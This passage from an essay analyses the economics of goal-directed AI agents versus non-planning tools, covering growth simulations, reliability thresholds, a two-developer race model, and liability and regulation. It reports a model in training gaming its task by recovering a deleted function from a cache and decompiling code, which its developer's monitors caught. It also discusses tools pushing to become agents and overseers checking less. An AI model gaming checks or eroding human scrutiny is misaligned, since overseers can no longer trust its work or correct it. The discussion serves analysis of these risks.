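Annual growth was 3.8 percentage points higher with agents than with tools on average, with a median difference of 2.6. Tools produced faster growth in about 2% of the simulations, by roughly a tenth of a point, when computing power was scarce and agents were inefficient. A few runs with explosive growth pull up the average GDP figure. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's by 2045.

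Agents come out ahead largely because of how Sytsma set up the comparison. Sytsma built the model so that the size of the human population limits growth in Tool World, and calls the result unsurprising for that reason. The model also treats agents as perfect substitutes for people, although Sytsma cites studies in which current AI complements human workers. It assumes that developers have solved alignment, that workers move smoothly to other jobs, and that countries don't compete strategically.

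The model measures the value of autonomy, so its 3.8 points aren't an estimate of the efficiency tax on systems that don't plan. For example, a tool that searches a million possible drug designs and recommends one belongs in Tool World, while purely reactive robots that replaced factory workers would be closer to Agent World.

Sytsma also estimates that the safety of tools would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for the growth lost up to 2045. The figure depends on how much a government dislikes risk. Safety could easily be worth that much if agents carry a real chance of catastrophe. But the estimate is for a choice made on behalf of everyone, and a company choosing a design has different costs and benefits.

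### From a performance gap to market pressure

The technical loss from not planning pushes developers towards goal-directed systems only if four conditions hold. The loss must show up in work that customers pay for, and those customers must care about it. Safer designs must be unable to do the work nearly as well. Much of the harm from any added risk must also fall on people other than the developer.

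The gap ranges from nothing on Atari games to about 90 percentage points for one language model on competition mathematics. In a commercial example, YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one that used reinforcement learning to take account of later effects. Gwern quotes the lead researcher, who in 2019 called the change the "largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years". Both systems chose videos automatically, so the gain came from training on later consequences, not from greater authority to act. The researcher also said that the new system could lead users towards a different state instead of recommending familiar content. This is a fair description of goal-directed behaviour, which some users might not want.

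Judging by prices, buyers value speed. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, lists the model at $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. A faster version with the same intelligence costs six times as much, and Cursor makes it the default. The company wouldn't do this if it expected most customers to object, though it doesn't report how many choose to pay. Delay evidently matters to human programmers as well as in automated trading, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

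Developers expect demand for agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft and Google promoted agents at their 2025 conferences. These announcements show what sellers hope for, which is weaker evidence than a measured benefit to buyers.

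Reliability limits how much an agent is worth. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cites tests by the evaluation organisation METR in which o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. If a successful run saves £60 of work and a failed one costs £100 to put right, the buyer loses £20 per task on average at a 50% success rate and breaks even at 62.5%. If a failure costs £6,000, the agent has to succeed about 99% of the time to break even. That may be why agents are better suited to programming, where tests catch many errors before they do damage, than to moving money between accounts.

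More training on outcomes can bring success rates past such thresholds, but it also creates failures that are harder to spot. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor used monitoring tools to catch the model recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache. In another case, the tools caught it decompiling code to reconstruct an interface it was meant to work out. Developers lose sales when a hack reaches customers and breaks their software, so they have a commercial incentive to prevent some bad behaviour.

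If buyers can easily check answers, a pretrained model given many attempts may be an adequate substitute for a goal-directed system. In the simulated shop, the 31-billion-parameter model needed only about three attempts to match its post-trained version. Extra attempts are little help, however, when a wrong one has already sent an email or spent money. The pretrained model also still acted as an agent, so it avoided outcome training but not autonomy. Proposals such as Scientist AI and AI services would be closer substitutes for some buyers, but nobody has shown that they can compete on performance.

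Cursor's own training includes a more encouraging case. A reward that comes only after hundreds of thousands of tokens gives little information about which decision was wrong. So Cursor inserts a short hint, such as a list of available tools, at the point of a mistake, then trains the model to behave the same way without the hint. Like MONA, this gives feedback on a single step, and Cursor adopted it to improve performance. But Cursor also kept the reward for the complete task, so the model still has an incentive to find strategies over many steps.

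A tool can also turn into an agent gradually. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* argues that, for almost any goal, the best plan a very capable tool could offer might be to turn the tool into an agent. The tool might also find a way to make people always follow its advice. That could happen even without scheming, because users who find the advice usually right will check it less. Gwern reports signs that work pressure was already leading some human overseers of military drones to approve decisions without proper scrutiny.

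### A simple race

A small model shows when a modest performance gap matters. Suppose two developers split a market worth £1 billion a year in profit, and both sell equally good systems that don't plan. Either can switch to a goal-directed design that performs 5% better. Switching adds a private cost c, which covers monitoring, insurance and compensation. It pays if

extra share of the market × £1 billion > c

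| Type of market | Share gained from a 5% lead | Extra profit before costs | Switch if c = £20 million? | Switch if c = £150 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers rarely change supplier | 1 point | £10 million | No | No |
| Buyers compare products | 10 points | £100 million | Yes | No |
| The best product takes everything | 50 points | £500 million | Yes | Yes |

In the middle market with the lower cost, one developer switches to gain £100 million, and the other follows to win it back. Each ends up with half the market, as before, but earns £480 million instead of £500 million. Neither will return alone to the old design, because that would save £20 million and lose £100 million. Both would earn more if a binding agreement kept them from switching.

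In the last market, the size of the gap hardly matters, because even a 1% lead would win everything. High-frequency trading comes close to this, since the fastest system gets the trade. In the first market, even a noticeable efficiency tax may not affect which design a developer chooses.

Restraint is harder when more developers compete, because a single developer that expects low costs can start the switch to goal-directed systems. Gwern makes a similar point about users, some of whom will choose agents whatever the rest prefer.

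Companies can tolerate an occasional pause more easily than a permanent restriction that slows their research, because a lasting difference in the rate of progress keeps widening the gap with rivals. METR found that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months. If that continues, a developer that pauses for two months to work on safety will face rivals whose models can handle tasks about 22% longer, and the gap will stay at 22% if both then progress equally fast. A developer whose design makes progress 5% slower would start with no gap, but after five years its rivals' models could handle tasks about 35% longer.

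### Liability and regulation

The race model counts a system's potential harm to outsiders only if the developer has to pay for it. Suppose the goal-directed design has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs the public £130 billion, which is an expected harm of £130 million a year. If the law made the developer pay in full, c would rise from £20 million to £150 million, and neither developer in the middle market would switch.

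But a company can't pay out more than it owns. If the developer has £10 billion in assets, the accident would bankrupt it, and the rest of the damage would fall on other people. Its expected payment is then only £10 million a year, which brings c to £30 million and makes switching profitable again. Liability therefore works better against frequent, moderate harms, such as corrupted files or mistaken payments, than against the rare disasters that worry safety researchers most. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could cover losses that large.

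Gwern expects legal regulation and fear of rare but very bad outcomes to slow the adoption of agents in some places, while the pressure to adopt them remains. A rule that binds every competitor can reduce that pressure by removing the advantage of switching first. In the middle market, a ban that both developers believed would hold would save each of them £20 million a year. The ban would be harder to maintain where the best product wins the whole market, or where some competitors are in countries without the rule.

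A badly aimed rule could also make systems more goal-directed. According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned that a limit on pretraining would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and time to find better training methods. A cap on total training computation would be harder to get around in this way, but it is also becoming less precise. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that better algorithms and reinforcement learning have been extending what models can do. Final training runs are also only a small share of the computing that developers pay for, at least at the three companies Epoch AI examined, OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. To discourage goal-directed designs specifically, a regulator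 would need to know how a developer rewards its models and over how many steps, which is harder to observe from outside than the size of a data centre.
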